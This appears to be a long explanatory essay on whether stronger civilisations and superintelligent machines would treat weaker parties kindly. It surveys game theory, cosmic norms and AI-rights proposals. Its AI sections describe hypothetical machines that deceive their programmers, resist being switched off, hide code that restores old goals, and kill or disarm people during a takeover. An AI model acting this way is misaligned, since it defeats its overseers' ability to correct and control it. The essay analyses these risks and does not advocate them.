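Nuclear weapons have been ahead of defences for decades, and no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack. Defences have done better against some other dangers. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing into it. But defences can also be used as weapons. Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to push asteroids away from Earth could also push them toward it.

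Distance between settlements may be a civilisation's best defence against destroying itself. Suppose a civilisation has settled ten star systems, and each has a 10% chance of destroying itself in any century. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten are destroyed in the same century is one in ten billion, and the survivors can resettle the empty systems. Such a civilisation could remain violent and still survive for a very long time. The survival argument would apply to it only if a single disaster could reach every settlement, as a hostile artificial mind or a self-copying weapon might.

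The danger also depends on how many people control the weapons. If a million people could each destroy a civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk would be 0.1%. The civilisation would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years. With ten billion such people, it would almost certainly be gone within a year. Making the average person kinder would not help much, because a few exceptions could still destroy everyone.

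A civilisation in this position could try to make all its members harmless, or it could restrict their access to dangerous technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the second response in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), arguing that if mass destruction became cheap and easy, preventing it might require extensive surveillance and much stronger global government. Step 1 of the survival argument may therefore lead to centralised power instead of compassion.

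### Rule by a single power

Bostrom calls a world with one decision-maker at the top a singleton. The decision-maker could be a dictator, an artificial mind or a democratic world government. Cannon (2024), in *Blockchain Defenses Against the Singleton*, calls singletons the greatest threat to humanity's future and argues that a powerful central government would be an attractive target for a superintelligence. Cannon (2021), in *Why Decentralization Is Essential to Human Thriving*, treats decentralisation as a condition for a good future.

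These may be good reasons to avoid a singleton, but they do not make one unlikely. A ruler that has disarmed everyone else faces no war with equals, so it can last without giving any weight to its subjects' welfare. It might still be kind, and a democratic world government could protect its weakest citizens better than quarrelling states do. But a cruel government with the same monopoly of force could also survive, so a singleton's survival would be little evidence of its kindness.

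Cannon's 2010 article replied to Joshua Fox, who had argued in a talk that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. Fox used people's treatment of horses to show that the strong may stop being kind to those who are no longer useful. Cannon thought this overlooked the growing influence of the animal rights movement. That movement has changed laws, but people now kill many more animals than they did before it grew.

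Cannon also questioned whether a mind that destroys the conditions for pursuing its own goals should be called superintelligent. A machine whose goal is to win at chess, for example, might undermine that goal by destroying the world in which people play. This is a reason to expect an intelligent ruler to avoid recklessness, but the ruler could preserve what its goals require and still take everything else.

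### Cooperation that looks like compassion

If power remains spread out, Cannon expects civilisations to cooperate so extensively that their conduct becomes "practically indistinguishable from compassion". This is plausible for equals who trade with and can hurt one another, because an indifferent agent with enough to lose behaves like a kind one.

The resemblance may end when one partner loses its leverage. Cannon (2024) himself writes in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* that intelligence tends toward cooperation when its power is close to that of other intelligences. The Athenian envoys also limited justice to parties of equal power. In the Christian Transhumanist Association's podcast episode *God & the Cosmic Host with Lincoln Cannon*, Cannon argues that you cannot be genuine friends with someone who could not be your enemy. An isolated tribe or a flock of hens could never be an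 enemy to a superhuman civilisation.

Cooperation among equals could still help the weak, because partners may not stay equal. Suppose civilisation A has a valuable partner, B, and a powerless neighbour, C. B knows that A may one day become much stronger, and the best evidence of how A would treat B then is how it treats C now. If the partnership is worth 100 to A and robbing C is worth 5, A should leave C alone whenever the robbery has more than a 5% chance of ending the partnership. Civilisations might even come to prefer sincerely compassionate partners, since a partner that only pretends to be compassionate is dangerous once it becomes stronger.

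This is probably the best case for a link between cooperation and real compassion. But it requires B to find out about the robbery and conclude that A might rob B too. European states often did not reason this way about one another. They traded and made treaties with each other for centuries while conquering peoples on other continents, and a government that treated its colonies brutally could remain a respected ally. B may instead conclude that A is cruel to outsiders but loyal to partners, and it may want a share of what A takes from C.

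### A stronger judge

A civilisation that is strong today may also meet a stronger one later. Suppose each civilisation meets a weaker one, which it can rob or share with, and may later be the weaker party in another meeting. Robbing gives the robber 3 and the victim 0, while sharing gives each 2. All of them could follow the rule of sharing with those who shared with the weak and robbing those who did not.

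Under this rule, a civilisation that shares gives up 1 now, but if it later meets a stronger one, it gets 2 instead of 0. A selfish civilisation should therefore share if it has at least a 50% chance of such a meeting. Punishing a robber is easy because the stronger party gains from it. Rewarding a civilisation that shared is harder because the stronger party has to give up 1, and a selfish civilisation will do this only if it expects to be judged in turn.

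The rule fails if any civilisation knows that it is the strongest. It has no stronger civilisation to fear, so it robs the next strongest regardless of what that one has done. The next strongest can foresee this, so it has no reason to share either, and the same reasoning applies down to the weakest. Universal robbery is also stable, since nobody gains by being the first to share. The rule therefore works only if civilisations already follow it and each thinks that a stronger one may well exist.

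Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that no civilisation could ever be sure it is the strongest, because it cannot know what further technology is possible, and a more advanced civilisation might arrive from another galaxy. But a civilisation that cannot rule out a superior may still have much less than a 50% chance of meeting one.

A severe enough punishment can deter even when it is unlikely. If a selfish civilisation would gain 1 by mistreating the weak but lose 1,000 if punished, any chance of punishment above 0.1% is enough to deter it, because at 0.1% the expected loss equals the gain (0.001 × 1,000 = 1). An observer might be watching from a distance, or might have created the world as a simulation and can see everything in it.

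The same calculation also works for an observer with the opposite tastes. It might admire conquest, dislike leaving resources unused, or want dangerous young civilisations removed. Let p be the chance that an observer punishes robbery, and q the chance that one punishes restraint equally severely. Restraint then pays only if

1,000 × (p − q) ≥ 1

If p and q are both 0.3%, the two threats cancel out, and a selfish civilisation takes what it wants. Even if q is only 0.25%, the expected advantage of restraint is 0.5, which is less than the gain of 1. The stronger-observer argument therefore works only if there is reason to think that powerful observers prefer mercy. The survival argument would provide one if it showed that they are compassionate, but then the stronger-observer argument is no more convincing than the survival argument.

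Distance also weakens the threat. If news of the robbery and the punishment for it take 10,000 years to travel between the stars, a civilisation that discounts the future by just 0.1% a year values the penalty of 1,000 at less than 0.05. Lane expects very long-lived civilisations to discount the future much less than people do. They might therefore take such a distant threat seriously, though a young civilisation with new weapons might not.

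### Cosmic norms

In the outline draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) develops a broader version of the idea. He uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings' preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced alien civilisations, the operators of a simulation, superintelligences or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and so contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

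The members of the host may have agreed on norms, much as states have agreed on the Geneva Conventions. Bostrom thinks they might influence places they cannot reach by making their conduct in their own region depend on how they expect others to behave elsewhere, because those others may care about what happens in the host's region. A civilisation beyond their reach today may also come within it later.

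Bostrom offers moral reasons for respecting these norms as well as selfish ones. Someone sharing a sleeping compartment on a train should perhaps leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. The host may also know more about morality than we do. Bostrom therefore recommends humility, and suggests that any superintelligence humans build should be a good "cosmic citizen" that is modest, lawful and cooperative.

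Such norms could restrain a civilisation only if five conditions held. The host must exist, care about distant regions, agree on norms despite slow communication, and be able to reward or punish. Others must also be able to discover the norms. Advanced civilisations might instead hide, sleep through long ages or ignore everyone else. If each condition had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3%. A penalty of 1,000 would then mean an expected loss of about 30, which is still more than enough to deter a selfish civilisation from a gain of 1.

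The greater difficulty is that the norms might not protect the weak. Bostrom lists several ways the host might weigh its members' wishes, including one vote per person, one vote per civilisation, and "more powerful civilizations have more votes". Under the last, the powerless would have almost no say. His paper is mainly about what a weak newcomer such as humanity owes to the strong. He warns that caring only about humans and other life on Earth may be objectionable, so a good cosmic citizen might not always give priority to the people who built it.

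The selfish reasons may also disappear as a civilisation learns more. Bostrom notes that some of them depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed humanity might not share. A civilisation that behaves well because it might be watched could behave worse after finding good evidence that it is not. It would still have moral reasons to behave well if it cared about them.

Some philosophers think that agents can cooperate even without contact or punishment. Suppose two copies of the same program sit in separate rooms, and each must choose whether to cheat the other. Because they will choose alike, each copy's choice is evidence of what the other will do, which gives it a reason to cooperate. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, applies this to a universe so large that some distant civilisations probably think as we do. Each would promote the others'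 goals to some extent in its own region and take this as evidence that they do the same for it. In his model, what an agent gains depends on how common it thinks other kinds of agent are and on what those agents can do for its goals. Weak agents can do very little for anyone, so a selfish participant has almost no reason to include them, though the weak would benefit if other powerful participants cared about them. The argument also depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, since nothing an agent does causes the distant ones to help.

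### Whether to call out to the stars

People have to rely on arguments like these when deciding whether to send messages into space. In 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a short message toward a distant star cluster, and others have sent more since. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that contact could end badly for us, as it has for weaker societies on Earth that met stronger ones.

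HuffPost's *Cultural Evolution, Extraterrestrials, and Active SETI* includes a reply from Jill Tarter, a former director of the Center for SETI Research, which searches for signals from aliens. Tarter said it made no sense to her that a civilisation could survive far longer than ours and remain aggressive. She thought it would have to become cooperative to control its population growth and survive that long. She also cited a study of 31 hunter-gatherer societies as evidence that humans have become nicer.

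The HuffPost article rejects this because evolution has no goal. Aggression will persist wherever it works, and a civilisation that can leave its planet no longer has to limit its population. Growth might even become a cultural duty. The article adds that anthropologists studied those 31 societies after they had come into contact with modern, often imperialist states, so their violence may not represent the distant past. Turchin objects that even a civilisation at peace with itself need not extend that peace to another species.

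Opponents of sending messages also point out that selfless help is rare among animals on Earth, and that an intelligent species descended from solitary predators might have very different morals from ours. People now rush to save stranded whales that their ancestors would have eaten, partly because they know more about whales, but also because having plenty of other food has lowered G. Aliens might be just as generous once they have everything they need, or they might never think they have enough. Cannon (2015), in *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, likewise warns against carelessly assuming that the goals of alien or artificial minds will be compatible with ours.

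Even two peaceful civilisations might attack each other out of fear. Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity* illustrates this with two strangers who meet while lost in the woods. They would do best to find the way out together, but each may attack first in case the other does. The article reports a 2023 paper in which Steven Firth argues that this reasoning gives too much weight to safety and too little to the rewards of cooperation. He argues that any civilisation we meet must have learned to cooperate to develop its technology, and that both sides would gain a great deal by exchanging information.

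Whether a civilisation should show restraint depends on how much it could gain or lose. Suppose striking first is worth 3 and mutual cooperation is worth 4, but offering cooperation to an attacker leads to extinction, valued at −100. A civilisation should cooperate only if it is more than 99% sure that the other will too. If mutual cooperation is worth 100 instead, it needs to be only about 52% sure. Firth may be right that the benefits would be very large, but nobody can estimate them for a civilisation we know nothing about. A much stronger civilisation would also have less to fear from us and probably less to gain.

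Lane takes a darker view, based partly on the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin's picture of the universe as a dark forest, in which every civilisation hides and destroys any other it finds. Even a weak civilisation is dangerous, because its technology may improve very quickly and it could reveal another's position to a stronger civilisation. Lane cites a game-theoretic analysis by Yasser, who concluded that destroying every known civilisation and staying hidden is an equilibrium, meaning that no civilisation gains by changing its behaviour alone.

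But attacking may also be dangerous. Suppose a neighbour has a 1% chance of one day destroying us, and an attack on it has a 2% chance of revealing our position to a more powerful enemy. Attacking then doubles the risk. If no civilisation can be sure that it is the strongest, as Lane argues, every attacker has to consider who else might be watching. The attacker's fear would protect the weak, but it would give the strong no reason to help them.

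### Neighbours who keep quiet

Lane does not expect advanced civilisations to destroy every weaker one at once, or to colonise the Galaxy. He thinks that they would get most of their materials near home, because shipping them between stars would take too many resources, and that colonies would make them easier to find. They would want other worlds for their information, which takes few resources to send. A living planet might contain chemistry, inventions, art and history that exist nowhere else.

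He suggests that such a civilisation might expand through small probes that copy themselves. The first probes would settle on lifeless bodies and watch the nearby planets, then send others to any world that seemed worth closer study. At 1% of the speed of light, they could spread through the Galaxy's disc in about 5 million years. They would stay hidden because a planet's inhabitants, if they knew about the probes, might interfere, copy the technology or try to trace where it came from. Contact would also change the planet's culture and make its information less distinctive.

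The stronger civilisation would leave the weaker world its land and way of life, but for a selfish reason. In the inequality, V is the information that the planet will produce, so the arrangement resembles Olson's tribute, except that the subjects do not know they are providing it. G may also be small, since the Galaxy has at least 100 billion stars and a civilisation that wanted more material could take it from uninhabited systems. Even very slight concern for the inhabitants might then protect them.

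Astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations, which fits this picture but also fits a galaxy with nobody else in it. Lane goes further and thinks watchers are probably already near the Earth. He argues that humans are unlikely to be the first spacefaring civilisation in the Galaxy, that earlier ones are unlikely to have destroyed themselves or been wiped out by natural disasters, and that they have had plenty of time to find us. But there is no direct evidence that any such civilisation has ever existed.

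In Lane's account, the watchers would spare a world only while the value of its information outweighed the danger it posed. Their restraint would end once its science and technology had advanced too far, and they would then destroy it. He thinks rapid progress in artificial intelligence could soon make humans look like a threat.

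## Superintelligence and the long-term future

Even if people never meet a far stronger civilisation, they could build a far stronger mind. If they could not switch off a superintelligence and it needed nothing from them, they would be in the position of Hume's imagined creatures. Unless another powerful agent protected them, their survival would depend on how much weight the superintelligence gave to their welfare.

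Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, asked whether high intelligence alone would lead a machine to treat people well. They considered three ways it might: direct incentives to treat people well, a lasting disposition to do so, and valuing people's welfare for its own sake. They thought each was either insufficient or unlikely to work in a highly intelligent machine unless its designers deliberately made it benevolent.

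### Incentives, dispositions and values

Intelligence helps agents see when cooperation benefits them. *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2014) compared groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise similar. The groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but over repeated rounds cooperation became almost complete in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others. When people play only once, however, the more intelligent ones defect more often, according to *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*.

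These results are consistent if intelligence mainly helps people work out what benefits them, since someone who cheats in a single round has no future gains to lose. In a lecture that Cannon summarises, Fox argued that direct incentives depend on others being able to monitor, punish and reward, and that people may be unable to do this to a superintelligence. A superintelligence beyond such control would treat its dealings with people more like a single round.

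A lasting disposition to be kind can benefit whoever has it, because others trust someone whose character they can see and who can't change it at will. People can judge one another's characters to some extent, since they share the same emotions and find it hard to fake them for years. They might not be able to judge a machine's character, because it could be better at pretending than any person. It might also be able to change its own dispositions once it no longer needed anyone's trust.

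People who start out being kind for a reward sometimes come to value kindness itself, a change that JoshuaFox associates with Immanuel Kant. He considers this unlikely in a sufficiently powerful machine, because an agent that changes its goals usually becomes less likely to achieve its current ones. A mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her child, even if it promised her an easier life, because she would judge the pill by the love she has now. A machine that cared only about paperclips would refuse a change that made it care about people for the same reason.

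Cannon replies that people, and even existing computer programs, have competing goals and behave differently in different contexts. A mind like that might become kinder as it resolved its conflicts, but it might also resolve them by dropping a weak concern for people that got in the way of something it wanted more.

### Whether a wiser mind would have better goals

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, underlies this dispute. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Hume similarly thought that reason alone cannot give us our final goals. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, so it does not imply that the machines people build will be indifferent to humans.

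Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) object that the usual argument for danger from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass us concerns general intelligence, which might include the ability to reflect on one's goals. The claim that their goals could be anything concerns only skill at finding means to an end. They accept that a machine with only this narrower skill could still do very serious damage. The problem of restraint therefore remains, because the machine's inability to reflect on its goals would not make the people in its power any safer.

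Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* argues that a superintelligence with goals that were bad for humanity would usually keep them, however good it was at moral judgement. The superintelligence might know what morality required and not care. Some philosophers think this is impossible, because they hold that sincerely believing something is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on what could make the far future go well, points out that if these philosophers are right, agents might prefer not to learn moral truths that would interfere with what they want.

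### Rewriting one's own goals

An agent may have a selfish reason to change its goals if others will treat it better afterwards. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of a machine that wants only paperclips and fears that its programmers will switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires. Later, it gives a third of the weight to the flourishing of humanity. Because of these changes, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes strong enough to do so.

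The machine raises *a* in the inequality because it fears *R*, and *a* stays high after *R* has fallen to zero, so cooperation has turned into benevolence. Miller and colleagues think such a change generally requires three conditions. The machine must expect that changing its goals will serve the old ones better than keeping them, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goals at least partly.

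Suppose the machine has a 10% chance of deceiving its programmers and taking everything. If it sincerely changes its goals to give them half the weight, there is a 90% chance that they leave it running, and it then devotes half of its resources to paperclips. The change is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to it, compared with 0.1 for deception, so it changes. If deception had more than a 45% chance of working, it would prefer to keep its goals. But if people asked for only 1% of its resources, a sincere change would be worth 0.89, and the machine would prefer it unless deception had more than an 89% chance of working. A modest demand is therefore more likely to produce a sincere change.

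The method fails when the other side has nothing to trade. Miller and colleagues say that a machine would keep its original goals if it were much stronger than everyone around it, or expected to become dominant very quickly, because it would not need to worry about how others treat it. Weak parties could benefit from the method only if they used their leverage before losing it.

People would also have to check that the machine had really changed its goals. It would do best if they wrongly believed it had, so it might hide a program that later restored its old goals. Miller and colleagues expect a machine that had really changed to search for such programs, since it would no longer want its old goals back. But people who could not read its code well enough to find a hidden program could not be sure that the machine had searched honestly.

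A machine could also rewrite itself to be more dangerous. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. A machine could likewise give itself a desire for revenge so that others believed its threats. People facing such a machine might get a worse bargain than from an indifferent one.

Even a sincere change might not last if a stronger machine appeared. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser become allies and agree to value both products equally. A third machine then threatens war unless both learn to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. They agree because they expect the gain in thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of paperclips. People could lose the machines' concern for them in the same way, even after bargaining for it. The machines could prevent this by refusing any change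 that would be worse by their earlier goals, but people would have to insist on that condition from the start.

### How little kindness might be enough

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that people might survive a takeover by machines that cared about them only slightly. He discussed this online in 2023 with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI. Christiano thought humans would devote much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weaker agents. He found it plausible that AI systems would also have some such concern, and sparing people would take far less than a millionth of a spacefaring machine's resources.

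The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap for us and lose almost no energy. If it could eventually use 10²¹ similar stars, leaving people the whole solar system would reduce its energy supply by one part in 10²¹.

Yudkowsky replied in *ASIs Will Not Leave Just a Little Sunlight for Earth* (2024) that a superintelligence would not have a reason to leave us sunlight just because it would lose little by doing so. He compared it to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he put at $170 billion. The Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to about $77 of that fortune, but Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. The argument that sparing us would take few resources therefore works only if a is above zero.

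Soares doubted that a machine's slight concern for humans would take the form we want. A machine might give a little weight to something like human welfare, and satisfy that concern by making new, simpler beings that were easier to please. People have similarly bred some dogs into shapes that make it hard for them to breathe. Christiano's argument works only if the machine respects the wishes of the people who already exist, which is much more specific than being slightly nice.

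A machine's other small preferences could also outweigh its kindness. If it values leaving people alone at one millionth of everything it could have, but values experimenting on them at two millionths, it will experiment on them. Humans spend money on protecting animals and far more on raising them for food, because some of what we want from animals requires harming them. A machine with many slight interests in people would be safe only if its kind interests outweighed the harmful ones.

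It is hard to say whether current AI systems contain any lasting kindness. They learn from human writing, and developers then train them to be helpful and harmless. A 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment*, found that models trained to write flawed code also declared themselves Nazis and behaved badly in other ways. If bad traits occur together, perhaps good ones do too. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this a minor piece of good news but expresses strong doubt that the "goodness" inside these models is genuine. Many of Borah's artificial kings emptied the common pool, which also gives little reason for confidence.

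### Why a takeover is the most dangerous time

Sunlight may be the smallest part of what a machine gives up by sparing people. Leaving them alive could also delay its expansion or give them a chance to stop it. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding.

| What sparing people requires | Cost to the machine, as a share of everything it could have |
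|---|---|
| Leaving the Earth its sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Leaving people the whole solar system | 10⁻²¹ |
| Expanding one year later | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Accepting a 1% greater risk that the takeover fails | 10⁻² |

A machine that valued human survival at a millionth of everything it could have would easily accept the first three sacrifices. It would have to value human survival 10,000 times as much to accept the last. The same machine might therefore look after people once it was secure but kill them while they could still stop it.

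*Instrumental Convergence*, another part of the same online supplement, argues that a superintelligence would prefer faster plans because they leave less time for something to go wrong. It would also prefer plans in which others make few or no important decisions. People left free during a takeover could attack its computers or build a rival machine, so it would have reason to take away their freedom and perhaps kill them.

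Killing people could also increase the risk of failure. People who expect to die have a strong reason to fight, while those who expect to keep their homes may surrender. A machine that still depended on power stations and factories might also need their help. It might disarm people instead if it could do so with little effort. Its choice would depend on details of the struggle that nobody can now predict.

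Even Christiano, the best-known defender of slight kindness, thought a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing most people. In April 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%. Yudkowsky has suggested that a machine might store records of people's minds to sell to aliens one day, which would preserve something of us through V without any kindness.

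### Rights and contracts for machines

Another approach is to make peace more attractive to AI systems before they could win a war against people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and capable AI systems would start out in something like a prisoner's dilemma. People could switch the systems off or retrain them at any time, and the systems might try to disempower people first, so each side would have a reason to attack regardless of what it expected the other to do.

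Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue in court. A machine that can keep what it earns has something to lose in a war, and many small exchanges give each side a reason to preserve the relationship. They think these rights would do more for human safety than rules against mistreating machines, because people might not follow such rules if they gained nothing from them. They justify the rights by their benefit to safety, so their argument does not require machines to have feelings.

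In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that it matters more for robots to share our laws than our values. Young workers don't seize the savings of the old, partly because the laws that protect those savings also protect everyone else. Robots that relied on the same laws to deal with each other might likewise leave people's property alone.

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) suggested two ways to make conflict less likely if people could not build reliably safe machines. They could build machines whose goals take few resources to satisfy, and they could credibly promise to narrow the gap between what a machine would get by cooperating and what it would get by winning a conflict. If victory is worth 100 to a machine, defeat 0 and peace 5, it will attack when its chance of winning is above 5%. Raising the value of peace to 60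 raises that threshold to 60%.

On this reasoning, rights would help most with machines that have modest aims and could lose a conflict. A machine that wanted one laboratory and steady electricity might value peace at 95, and so have little reason to take any risk. A machine that wanted as many galaxies as possible would value a laboratory at practically nothing. A machine certain to win would attack unless it valued peace at the full 100, so rights would become less effective as people lost leverage.

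People would also have to make their promises believable. They could grant AI systems rights to get through a dangerous period and then repeal them, much as British rulers could stop paying the poor once the threat of revolution had passed. An AI system that expected this would have reason to attack early. Letting AI systems own computers and land would make the promise more credible because the systems could defend themselves, but it would also make a takeover easier.

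Trade might keep the peace for a while without keeping people prosperous. Machines that can copy themselves could do more and more work for less than a person needs to live on. Thompson (2025) shows only that a machine spares people while their output is worth more to it than the alternative. Hanson's comparison of robots to young workers does not settle the matter either, because young workers expect to be old one day, while robots do not expect to become human. Robots could agree to stop respecting people's property while still respecting each other's, as the Europeans did in Hume's example.

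### Whether patient altruists could win

A kind machine or person might still lose influence to rivals that kept all their resources for themselves. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano distinguished two ways the distant future could be good. People acting in their own interest might bargain their way to a world that is good to live in, or altruists might use their influence to create one. Natural selection seems to threaten the second possibility, because people who give resources away have less left for growth.

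He argued that selection need not favour selfishness. An altruist who cares about the distant future has the same reason as anyone else to survive, save and expand. She can put off helping others until she controls many more resources, while people who care mainly about their own lifetimes spend more now.

Suppose wealth earns 5% a year. Most people spend 3% of their wealth each year, so it grows by 2%, while patient altruists spend 1%, so theirs grows by 4%. If the altruists start with 1% of all wealth, they will own half of it after about 237 years and more than 99% after 500, without changing anyone's values or taking anyone's wealth. Altruists might also choose to have more children, which would spread their values if the children shared them.

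However, Forethought points out that this process selects for patience, whatever the patient person wants. Someone might want a million years of bliss for himself, a collection of galaxies, or ever more shrines to himself. If there are nine such people for every altruist, and each saves as much as the altruist does, altruists will never own more than a tenth of the wealth. The process also takes time, and 237 years will be too long if people or machines divide up the resources of space within the next few decades.

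Patience can even spread values that cause great harm. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), a paper for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor warn that humanity's survival does not guarantee a good future, because settling space could create suffering on an enormous scale, whether humans or AI systems did it. An agent that found suffering minds useful could save resources and expand just as patiently as one that wanted to protect them. Christiano's argument removes one reason for pessimism but doesn't show that kind values would win.

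Postponing altruistic spending also protects the altruists' values better than it protects the weak. An altruist competing for influence can postpone building hospitals, but if she postpones protecting a threatened people, they may be gone by the time she is rich. Protecting them now would make her wealth grow more slowly. If one machine's wealth grows by 4% a year and an otherwise identical machine's grows by 3.9% because it looks after people, the first will be about 15,000 times as rich after 10,000 years, and the second machine's kindness may then have little effect on the universe.

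### Competition that wears values away

Miller and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem. Many machines compete for resources they need to survive, all have the same technology, and none can safely be even slightly less competitive than its neighbours. If they also fail to agree on limits, each has to give up more and more of its original goals to become a better ally or a more frightening enemy. The survivors may end up with almost the same goals, and their original goals would hardly matter.

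These machines would value being trustworthy, since others want loyal allies. But they would be loyal only to partners who could return that loyalty, and any concern for anyone else would be a handicap.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, finds similar pressure in a future with emulations, computer programs that closely imitate particular human brains. Since emulations could be copied cheaply, a copy might willingly die for a group of its near-identical relatives. Groups whose members would make such sacrifices could outcompete others and override human values. These groups resemble the parochial altruists in Choi and Bowles's simulation, but their members would be far more alike than those of any tribe.

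Shulman also thinks such groups could make it easier to solve global coordination problems. Solving those problems could end the erosion of values. If the strongest agents divided up space and could enforce the agreement, a kind agent could use part of its share to help the weak without losing the rest to a rival. A single ruler could also help the weak without that risk. In either case, the fate of the weak would depend heavily on how early competition stopped, because concern for them might be among the first things agents gave up.

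### Trade between people who want different futures

If the strongest agents reach an agreement, altruists might get much of what they want without being a majority. Forethought compares them to a rich collector who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a small part of the world's wealth but can get most of the coins because nearly everyone else would rather have his money than the coins.

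The essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. According to the essay, most people with power probably won't both agree on which futures those are and want to bring them about. People already agree that health and wealth are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may disappear once everyone has plenty of both. Past moral progress often came from people who protested on their own behalf. Chickens cannot do that, and designers could make digital minds that never complained about their servitude.

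According to the essay, trade is more promising. Suppose most people want a pleasant human civilisation in our galaxy and care little about the rest of the universe, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Trade could also help those with no leverage. If treating digital workers decently reduced their owners' output by 1%, a minority with 5% of the world's income could pay the owners to do it.

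Trade works best when one side is easy to satisfy. Two groups that each want as many galaxies as possible, for incompatible purposes, have little to offer one another. Forethought guesses that if one person in 1,000 were altruistic, about one in 100 people with such unlimited wants would be. Altruists might therefore start with about 1% of the resources controlled by people with unlimited wants, and trade would add little to that share.

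Threats could ruin an otherwise good bargain. In one of the essay's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. A third party's concern normally protects the weak by raising S, but here it endangers the animals because it gives Alice a reason to threaten them.

Even a few executed threats could outweigh a great deal of good. Suppose agents use 99% of resources to create good lives and 1% to carry out threats, and each unit spent on causing suffering does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on good lives does good. The total is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, slightly worse than an empty universe. Superintelligent advisers might make unbreakable contracts, but Forethought is not sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

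The philosopher William MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5% to 10%. Much of his hope depends on power staying spread out. If only a few people or machines controlled everything, perhaps none of them would care about the weak, and anyone else who did would have nothing to trade with them.
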